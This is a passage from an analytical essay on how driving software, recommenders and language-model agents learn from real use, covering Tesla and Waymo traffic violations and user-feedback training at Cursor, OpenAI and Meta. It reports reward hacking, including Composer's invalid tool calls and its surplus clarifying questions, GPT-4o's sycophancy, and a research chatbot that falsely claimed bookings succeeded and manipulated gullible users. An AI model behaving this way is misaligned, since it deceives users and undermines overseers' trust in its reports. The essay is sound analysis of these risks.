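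Elluswamy explained the problem with a statistic, but reports of it differ. In Kothari's version, only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first put the figure at about 5%, and his companion corrected him, saying that 0.5% of drivers stop completely at *all* stop signs.

The difference matters for training. Suppose Tesla had recorded each driver at 20 stop signs, and each driver had a 77% chance of stopping fully at any one sign. Only 0.5% of drivers would have stopped fully at all 20, but most of the recordings would still show full stops. If 0.5% is instead the share of full stops, only one recording in 200 would show one.

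Imitation probably caused the rolling stop, since Tesla trained the network to mimic drivers and then had to train it further to make full stops. But a single rolling stop in a demonstration could have another cause, such as misjudging the line. Comparing version 12 with a version trained only on full stops would show whether imitation was the cause.

If imitation caused the rolling stops, the network was doing what Tesla had trained it to do. Human driving was the proxy for good driving, but people often roll through stop signs, so a network that copies them more accurately breaks the law more often there. Drivers might not endorse the habit if they thought about it, just as people scroll on impulse through posts they would rather skip.

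### How reweighting changes what an imitator learns

Suppose a training set has 1,000 clips of quiet stop signs. In five of them the driver stops fully, and in the other 995 the driver rolls through at 4 mph. A network that learns how likely each action is, and then picks an action with that probability, will stop fully 0.5% of the time. Engineers can change this by counting each full stop *w* times, which has the same effect as adding copies of those five clips. The chance of a full stop becomes

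5*w*/(5*w* + 995).

If a network outputs a single best estimate and its training penalizes squared errors, it instead learns the weighted average of the drivers' speeds.

| Weight on each full stop | Chance of a full stop, if the network picks among actions | Speed, if the network averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.98 mph |
| 199 | 50% | 2 mph |
| 1,791 | 90% | 0.4 mph |

With a weight of 199, the averaging network rolls through the stop at 2 mph. No driver in the data did this, and it is still illegal.

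Large weights also make the network depend heavily on five clips. If a parked van blocked the driver's view in four of them, the network might learn to stop only when the view is blocked. Collecting more examples of full stops is safer, and a large fleet makes this easy. If only one in 200 stop-sign encounters is a full stop, a million cars that each pass two stop signs a day would still record 10,000 full stops daily. Adding recordings without selecting for full stops wouldn't help, because the share of full stops would stay at 0.5%.

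The evidence that changing the mix of training data works comes from other kinds of scene, such as the rare ones that Zheng and colleagues added to Li Auto's data. But they measured how closely the model matched human drivers, whereas the aim at a stop sign is for the car to stop fully, which most human drivers don't do.

### Later recalls and investigations

In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars that had or were about to receive the test version of Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four situations in which the software might violate "local traffic laws or customs":

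- driving through an intersection late in a yellow light
- how long the car stayed still at a stop sign, particularly when nobody else was around
- adjusting speed where the limit changes
- leaving a turn-only lane to continue straight ahead

*Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reports that NHTSA had found the problems in its own tests. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall. It had received 18 warranty claims that might be related, and it knew of no injuries.

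People do all of these things, so the software may have copied them from human drivers, but this is not established. Tesla reported no cause, and hand-written rules still determined many of the software's driving decisions at the time.

Tesla had switched to the end-to-end design long before October 2025, when NHTSA began investigating an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas for running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

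Some of the cars apparently stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection anyway. Few people do that habitually, so the network may instead have learned a misleading cue, such as moving off when the cars in the next lane do, even if only that lane has a green light. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so something about its layout or signals may have caused the errors. NHTSA has not named a cause, and imitation is only one possibility.

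In December NHTSA demanded detailed records from Tesla, including records of violations at railroad crossings. By then the agency had 80 complaints and reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most answers to 23 February. 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reported that in early September 2026 the investigation was still at its first stage and had not led to a recall.

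NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a newer allegation, a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 cars, drive too fast near schools. Imitation would explain this behavior better, because speeding is a very common human habit. So far, the evidence is the complaint and three videos, and in October NHTSA was still deciding whether to investigate.

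Waymo's recall over school buses shows how a car can break a traffic law for reasons unrelated to copying human drivers. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. After an August update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, some cars wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo fixed this by making the software prioritize staying put over getting out of the way.

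Violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The known error in this case was the remote worker's, but five other vehicles passed the same bus, and a network trained on scenes like this could well learn to pass school buses.

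In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for school-bus violations was adequate, because most of the violations happened after Waymo had finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet determined why the later violations happened.

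### Whether a rolling stop is safe enough

There is a reasonable argument for the rolling stops Tesla introduced in 2020. If nobody else is near the intersection and the view is clear, a full stop protects no one. A car at 5.6 mph can stop in about a metre. Other drivers are also used to rolling stops, and a car that stops fully at an empty intersection may surprise the driver behind it.

But the conditions depended on what the car detected. If it missed a cyclist, a full stop would have given it more time to detect the cyclist. The fourth condition covers only moving cars, so as written it doesn't rule out rolling through while another driver waits at the intersection.

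The lack of known crashes is weak evidence that the rolling stops were safe, because Tesla didn't report how many its cars had made. A million rolling stops without a crash would show only that the crash rate was probably below three per million. If each of the 53,822 cars made one rolling stop a day, a rate of three per million would mean about 60 crashes a year.

Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, describes a July 2025 crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a turning car, killing the other car's driver. Tesla told NHTSA that its driver assistance was engaged. Investigators have not established why the Tesla didn't stop. The crash can't settle the argument about rolling stops, because Tesla's 2020 function was meant to operate only when no other car was moving nearby.

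The law requires a full stop at a stop sign even when the intersection is empty, and NHTSA did not have to show that rolling stops had caused crashes. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the agency noted only that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. Drivers also remain legally responsible for what the car does under Full Self-Driving, so a Tesla owner could have got a ticket for a manoeuvre that Tesla had designed.

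The legal standard seems better for a fleet. A company that programs or trains its cars to roll through stop signs decides for everyone who encounters those cars, whereas a driver who does it is judging a single intersection. If Tesla could show with data that rolling stops are safe, it could argue for changing the law.

### Ways to remove a copied habit

One remedy is to imitate only good drivers. Musk's warning about mediocre data suggests this approach, but he didn't report testing it. Selecting by driver could also waste useful recordings. If only 0.5% of drivers stop fully at every sign, Tesla would discard the recordings of the other 99.5%, including everything they do well. It makes more sense to drop or correct individual clips. Correcting recordings worked for Ren and colleagues' takeover data, although their tests didn't focus on traffic laws.

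Explicit rules are more precise. A rule can require a speed of exactly zero, and engineers can inspect it or switch it off, which is why Tesla could plan to end its rolling stops within weeks of deciding to. Waymo's separate path-checking system enforces traffic laws with such rules. But a rule about stop signs works only if the car recognizes the sign, and Waymo's school bus recall shows that one designed priority can override another.

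Reinforcement learning can teach a car to stop fully even if few drivers do, but only with the right reward. Suppose the car loses one point for each second a trip takes and a million points for a crash. A full stop takes three seconds longer than a rolling stop, so it loses three more points. A rolling stop raises the chance of a crash by one in a million, an average loss of one point. A car that maximizes this reward will roll through, even if its training included no examples of people doing so. To make it stop, the designers would have to add a penalty of more than two points for breaking the law. If they defined a stop as reaching zero speed for an instant, the car might learn to stop only that briefly.

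Developers often start with an imitation model and limit how far reinforcement learning can move it away from human behaviour. In a common version, the new probability of each action is proportional to its old probability multiplied by

exp(*r*/β),

where *r* is the reward and β sets how strongly the model must stay close to its starting point. Raising the chance of a full stop from 0.5% to 90% requires the reward for stopping to exceed the reward for rolling by about 7.5β. If β is large, the model keeps people's bad habits along with their skills.

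Jeon and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning model without traffic lights, so its low collision rate is evidence about avoiding crashes but does not show whether the model would obey signals.

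## Early results from language models trained on user feedback

Developers train language models much as carmakers train driving software, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reward usually comes from paid annotators or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. A few companies now also use their customers' reactions, and some have tested the resulting models on live users.

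### Fewer code suggestions, about as many accepted

Cursor's suggestion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. User reactions to an older version would bias its training, a problem that YouTube corrected mathematically. Cursor avoids it by releasing each new version quickly and collecting fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but have fewer bad ones to ignore. For example, users who accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79, and reject 49 instead of 70.

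The main improvement is therefore in when the model shows a suggestion. A separate filter might have achieved some of this, like the one GitHub's Copilot reportedly had in 2022, which hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Acceptance also doesn't measure whether the code was good. GitHub has since reported a 20% rise in accepted characters that stay in the code, but Cursor did not report this measure for Tab.

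### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor then applied live training to Composer, its coding agent. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so live sessions provide real reactions that simulated training lacks.

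In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and users had been keeping 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. Cursor published no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses may have caused some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

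Live training is still a small part of how Cursor builds the agent. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano called it "pretty inefficient". In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare its good attempts with its bad ones. With a live user, the model gets only one attempt, so it is hard to tell whether a bad result came from a poor attempt or a difficult task. The model also has to be good before live training starts, or nobody will use it and give feedback. Composer 2 got most of its ability from an existing open model, further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Cursor attributed the improvements in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods.

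### How Composer avoided penalties

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. On tasks Composer was likely to fail, a real attempt usually earned a negative reward, which made such attempts less likely in future, while an invalid call received no penalty. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the discarded examples and counting them as failures.

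Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made. It could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward did not penalize asking too many, and the rate of edits dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which suits a tool that offers unrequested suggestions, but someone who gives an agent a task wants it done.

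This behaviour could also inflate the A/B results. If Composer skips the edits that users are most likely to undo, a larger share of the edits it makes will persist, even though it does less work. Cursor did not report how many edits each version made in the test.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and object when it isn't. Their objections make each hack much like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. That is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture this.

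Cursor's examples only partly support the argument. Users' reactions could not correct the broken calls while Cursor was discarding the examples that contained them, and the company doesn't say how it found them. It noticed the excessive questions because engineers were tracking the rate of edits, which they could also have done in a simulation. The argument is even weaker when users like the result of the hack.

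### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI later admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy".

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of the individual changes.

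OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

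Wider use exposed the problem within days, as Cursor's argument would predict, and far faster than Facebook dealt with its angry emoji. But real users had already tried the model in the A/B test, and their reactions had favoured releasing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure affected a lot of people. A programmer usually finds out fairly soon whether code works, but someone told that an impulsive plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up immediately and regret the plan months later.

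OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

### Training for hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of a user reward's effect, because the team trained three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in the weight on that reward. The reward was based on the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. The team trained a model to predict hearts and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety.

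| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The data on hearts come from a live A/B test with about a million prompts per version. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The helpfulness scores come from a model trained on annotators' judgments.

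Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts learned to produce goodbyes too early, sometimes in every reply. Replies from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's.

However, the goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of replies raises the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers also noticed. Whether that tone was reward hacking is less clear. Some people may prefer a cheerful assistant, but the drop in helpfulness suggests that the tone made replies less helpful.

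Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in the second week. People who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and return more often, so this correlation doesn't show that extra hearts make people return.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta has also published a longer record, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. The team ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version against the one before it. Seven of the eight raised both "breadth", which measures how regularly people use the characters, and "depth", which measures how much active users engage. The largest gains were 8.8%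 in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The main reward behind these gains came from annotators, who compared pairs of replies. The team used user reactions only to help select training examples, because it considered them too easy to exploit as a direct reward. People tend to ignore a clarifying question and reward the final answer, so thumbs-up ratings favour long answers over questions, the opposite of Composer's problem. Positive reactions are also more common in some kinds of conversation, so a reward model can learn to recognize romantic role-play, for example, instead of judging the quality of a reply.

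The twelfth version shows what can happen when training optimizes a learned reward too strongly. Meta's reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, above the typical range of 50 to 65%. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The reward model's errors had concentrated in the replies it scored highest, as errors do at the top of a ranking. The team has since tried to keep this preference rate below 65%.

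Fresh data made a large difference. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. The first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The reward models also went out of date. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 55% of comparisons from a late-December batch of live chats, barely better than chance. Adding the December data raised agreement to 67%.

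Higher engagement may not be good for the people who chat with these characters. Meta selected examples partly by whether a user would reply within ten minutes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, and that they also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already attached to the chatbot may have prompted such messages. But a model rewarded for longer conversations could learn to produce them.

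### Singling out gullible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training could lead to. To avoid putting real people at risk, they had a language model play the users and rate a small chatbot's replies. They then trained the chatbot on the ratings and repeated the process several times.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking.

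In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them were gullible and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged the behaviour in them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This earned good ratings from both groups, whereas encouraging everyone would have earned poor ratings from most users.

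Ordinary tests could easily miss manipulation that targets a small group of users. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-up to 40% of replies, and manipulation raises this to 90% among the 2% who are gullible. The overall rate rises only from 40% to 41%, which a company might welcome as a normal improvement. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same as before training. Mixing in safety training improved the scores of other manipulative models but didn't remove much of their harmful behaviour.

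The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, and they acknowledge that some scenarios are unrealistic, so the experiments can't show how often this would happen in a real product. They do show a limit to Cursor's argument, since users who believe the booking went through or enjoy the bad advice won't file a complaint.

### How the gains compare with those in recommenders

The results from 2026 vary a lot in quality. *SERM* (2026) describes a model that judges the relevance of search results and learns partly from user feedback. In a live A/B test, negative feedback fell by 1.2% and 14-day user retention rose by 0.036%. *Sports Agent* (2026) reports a much larger gain for a "self-evolving" assistant that answers questions about sports data. After the change, 2.39 times as many new users returned exactly seven days later. But the paper compares users in July with users in October,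 when different sports are in season, so the gain may have little to do with the assistant.

Other methods have not yet been tested with live users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as feedback. If a user replies that they wanted the code in Python, the method works out how the model would have answered had it known this, and trains the model towards that answer. Training on public chat logs improved scores on standard benchmarks. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a mental health chatbot, Ash, partly on a prediction of whether the user will come back. People who use Ash more tend to improve more, but they may keep using it because they are improving. The researchers tested the new versions on simulated users who continued 1,500 real conversations.

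| System | Comparison | Metric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Previous model | Accepted suggestions (calculated) | About +1% |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | A/B test | Edits that persist | +2.28% |
| Meta assistant | Same training without the heart reward | Hearts | +9.7% and +28% |
| Meta characters, best version for breadth | Previous version | Breadth | +8.8% |
| Meta characters, twelfth version | Previous version | Breadth | +0.05% |
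| *SERM* | A/B test | 14-day retention | +0.036% |

Some of these gains are far above the roughly 1% typical of mature recommenders, partly because the metrics differ. A 28% increase in hearts is an extra 280 per million replies, and hearts don't measure how much people used the assistant. Meta's breadth metric is a fairer comparison because it resembles Netflix's count of days with at least one play. One new version of the characters raised breadth by 8.8%, about 40 times the 0.21% that Netflix gained from two months of updates.

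Meta's product was less than a year old, however, and had more obvious faults to fix. New features unrelated to learning from feedback also helped. Letting people ask a character for pictures, for example, raised breadth by 1.7%. A seven-day test may also reflect curiosity that soon fades.

The A/B tests are good evidence that these updates changed what users did, but they seldom isolate the effect of user feedback, because most of the updates changed several things at once. The best exceptions are Meta's heart experiment and its comparison of fresh and old conversations. None of the reports plots the gain against the amount of feedback, so they can't show whether returns are levelling off. None includes a long-term holdback to show whether the gains last. As with recommenders, companies choose what to publish, but Meta and OpenAI both described failures, which makes their accounts more credible.

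## Where the comparison with language-model agents breaks down

People who expect language-model agents to gain little from learning on the job often point to recommenders and self-driving cars. In steps, this argument from precedent goes as follows:

1. Recommenders and driving fleets learned from use at enormous scale.
2. Their returns diminished, and they came to serve their proxies at the expense of the real goal.
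3. Agents would learn from use in the same way.
4. We should therefore expect diminishing returns and gamed proxies from agents too.

Recommenders clearly learned at enormous scale. Self-driving fleets are a weaker example, because Tesla left nearly all of its fleet's driving out of its training data. Diminishing returns are well documented for particular models and metrics. But Waymo's rate of airbag crashes kept falling after its first 71 million driverless miles, so self-driving as a whole has not clearly reached a plateau. Most of the evidence of proxy metrics being gamed comes from recommenders.

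The most doubtful step is the claim that agents would learn in the same way. The two earlier cases are weak evidence about agents unless the causes of their results also apply to agents. Some do. The error in an estimate from *n* examples shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* whatever the learner is estimating, so agents would also have that kind of diminishing return. Other causes are specific to one product. For example, Netflix competes for a limited number of free evenings, and software development has no obvious equivalent.

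### Three kinds of task

An open-ended agent is a language model that carries out varied tasks by running commands, searching the web, editing files or sending messages.

| | Recommenders | Driving | Open-ended agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices available | Items in a catalogue, from 16 to millions | Steering and acceleration | Almost any text or command |
| Length of a task | One choice, or a session | Minutes to hours | Minutes to days |
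| Feedback per task | A click or none, sometimes a rating | Takeovers, near misses, and the driver's own actions when a person drives | Often one verdict, sometimes test results along the way |
| Delay | Seconds to hours, or weeks for return visits | Seconds for most mistakes | Up to an hour for short coding tasks, months for a business plan |
| Cost of a mistake | Usually a lost click, with slower harm to some users | Injury or death | From a wasted minute to a serious data leak |
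| Ease of simulation | Poor, because the user's reaction is the hard part | Good for roads, worse for other people | Good for computers, poor for users |
| Stability of the goal | One metric for years, while tastes drift | Very stable | Changes with each request |
| Transfer between tasks | Mostly between similar users or items | Considerable between cities | Possibly wide, but hardly measured |

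Cursor's Tab is a language model, but its training resembles a recommender's because it makes one suggestion, which the user accepts or rejects within seconds. Results from Tab are therefore a poor guide to an agent that works alone for hours.

### One verdict for hours of work

If half of Tab's 400 million daily requests lead to a suggestion that someone accepts or rejects, Cursor gets 200 million judgments of single actions every day. An agent that completed a million two-hour tasks a day and got a clear verdict on one in ten would give its developer 100,000 verdicts a day, or 2,000 times fewer.

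Each verdict is also less informative about any one action. Suppose the developer wants to know which of two ways of handling a situation is better. For a single suggestion, the better way might raise acceptance from 30% to 40%. Detecting that difference takes 336 judgments of each, by the usual formula for A/B tests, 16σ²/δ². In a task with hundreds of actions, the same choice might raise the chance of success only from 50% to 51%. Detecting that takes 40,000 verdicts on each, about 120 times as many. Because the agent's developer also gets fewer verdicts, answering such a question takes about 240,000 times as long as it does for single suggestions.

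These numbers are invented, and they leave out some things that help with learning. An agent sees error messages and test results while it works, and a model can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Users' verdicts may also be better. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be "less frequent but also crisper", because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. A programmer who accepts a working feature gives better evidence that the code is useful than one who accepts half a line.

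Language-model agents can also wait longer for feedback. Yahoo's news recommender could update every five minutes, or 288 times a day, whereas an agent whose tasks take two hours can act, see the result and try something new at most 12 times a day. More users provide more tasks at once, but each task still takes two hours.

### What agents have that recommenders lacked

A recommender learns from whether users click, whereas an agent's user can explain what went wrong. A user who writes "Our invoices are in euros, and you assumed dollars" gives both the mistake and the remedy, and the model's pretraining has already covered invoices and currencies. One example may therefore be enough if the company adds the sentence to the agent's instructions, but the lesson helps only that company. To improve the model for everyone, the developer would have to recognize a more general lesson, such as checking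 the currency first, and train the model on it.

Some tasks also have results that software can check, which is central to the optimistic case that Silver and Sutton (2025) make in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that useful human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out, and that the data agents generate by acting will eventually far exceed it. Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

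AlphaProof is strong evidence that learning from experience can go far beyond imitation, but weaker evidence for learning from deployment, because generating those 100 million proofs required no users. Users' data adds less when a developer can produce unlimited practice in-house. Deployment should matter most for work that no program can check, although that work also has the worst feedback.

Checkable results can still mislead. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model can learn to split code into artificially small functions to score better on a complexity measure. A proof checker is much harder to game this way, provided the statement to be proved is the right one.

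Agents may also be able to reuse more of what they learn. Knowing that one subscriber likes Danish crime series is little help with subscribers who have different tastes, while learning to back up a database before changing it could help in thousands of companies. Training on public chat logs has improved models' scores on standard benchmarks, which is some evidence of such transfer. However, most live tests measured results only in the product that supplied the feedback.

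Language-model agents have more room to improve than recommenders or self-driving cars. Even a perfect recommender can't get people to use it for more than 24 hours a day, and a car can't have fewer than zero crashes. Each agent task also has a limit, such as an invoice with no errors, but there are always longer and harder tasks to move on to.

### Where agents have the harder problem

In a long task, it is hard to work out which action caused a failure. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of ruining the task, it will succeed only about 37% of the time, and a failing grade for the whole task doesn't show which action ruined it. Mathematical corrections for long sequences of actions have enormous variance. Agents can recover from some mistakes, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file, but they can't unsend an email.

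Much of the relevant information is also private or unwritten. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that organizations rely on much unwritten knowledge, so agents may have to learn separately in each industry or even each company. Privacy rules and fear of exposing sensitive data also limit which data developers can combine. Cursor is exploring versions of its agent for particular organizations, which could capture some of this local knowledge, but a single organization provides little feedback. A firm whose staff judge 200 tasks a day would need 400 days to detect the one-point difference in the earlier example, and its ways of working may have changed by then.

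Agents also lack a common measure of success. Watch time can be measured for every video, however badly it reflects value, but no similar number covers fixing a bug, planning a wedding and writing a grant application. Silver and Sutton propose a second network that turns each user's goal into a reward. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would adjust the reward over time, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

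The proposal handles varied goals better than one fixed metric could. It also answers part of the argument from precedent, because a reward that people keep correcting should do less damage than one that nobody revises. But the signals Silver and Sutton suggest for building rewards include likes, visits and sales, which recommenders have already optimized. Satisfaction is also a proxy, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. At Facebook, staff already knew the reward was faulty, but getting permission to change it was slow, and a better learning algorithm would not have fixed that delay. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their method can't guarantee perfect alignment.

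The most worrying difference is that an agent can understand the person who judges it. A recommender can raise its score only through what it shows and when. An agent can also explain, reassure and leave things out, whereas a car has no comparable way to persuade its passengers that it avoided a collision. After a two-hour task, many users will read the agent's summary instead of checking all the work, so the agent produces both the work and much of the evidence about its quality. The simulated booking assistant exploited this when it learned to claim success.

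### Whether driving is a guide to the pace

Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, sees self-driving as a warning that a good demonstration can be far from a product. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, he pointed out that a truck drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and recalled a seemingly perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, when large driverless services were still years away. He thinks serious software has the same problem, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal details, but that casual programming doesn't, because little depends on the result.

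Karpathy was particularly critical of agents at the time. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, reported his complaint that the industry was presenting "slop" as amazing, though he also called the remaining problems surmountable. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he later said that things had "changed fundamentally" as of December and that agents had really started to work. He thus revised his assessment of how good agents were, but he didn't withdraw the point that each further step in reliability takes a lot of work.

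Narayanan and Kapoor explain the slow pace by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero could go from beginner to superhuman in hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. That cycle took over two decades because companies could expand each round only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder form of this difficulty for agents that book travel or handle customer service.

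If they are right about the cause, the pace should depend on how much harm a mistake can do, and so far it seems to. Cursor can retrain its coding agent every few hours because programmers see the edits and can reject them. An agent that pays suppliers or changes patients' prescriptions would need far more testing between versions. Silver and Sutton accept a related limit, since even an AI-designed drug has to go through lengthy trials. They think such delays could usefully slow AI's self-improvement.

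Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a failure that more data would not have prevented. The medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made. Records of office work can create a similar problem. An agent that learns from old files how to approve expense claims might rely on a manager's note that won't exist when the agent has to decide.

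### Rapid progress, mostly from other sources

Agents have improved much faster than the driving precedent would suggest. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

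The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Increasing the horizon by the same factor also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

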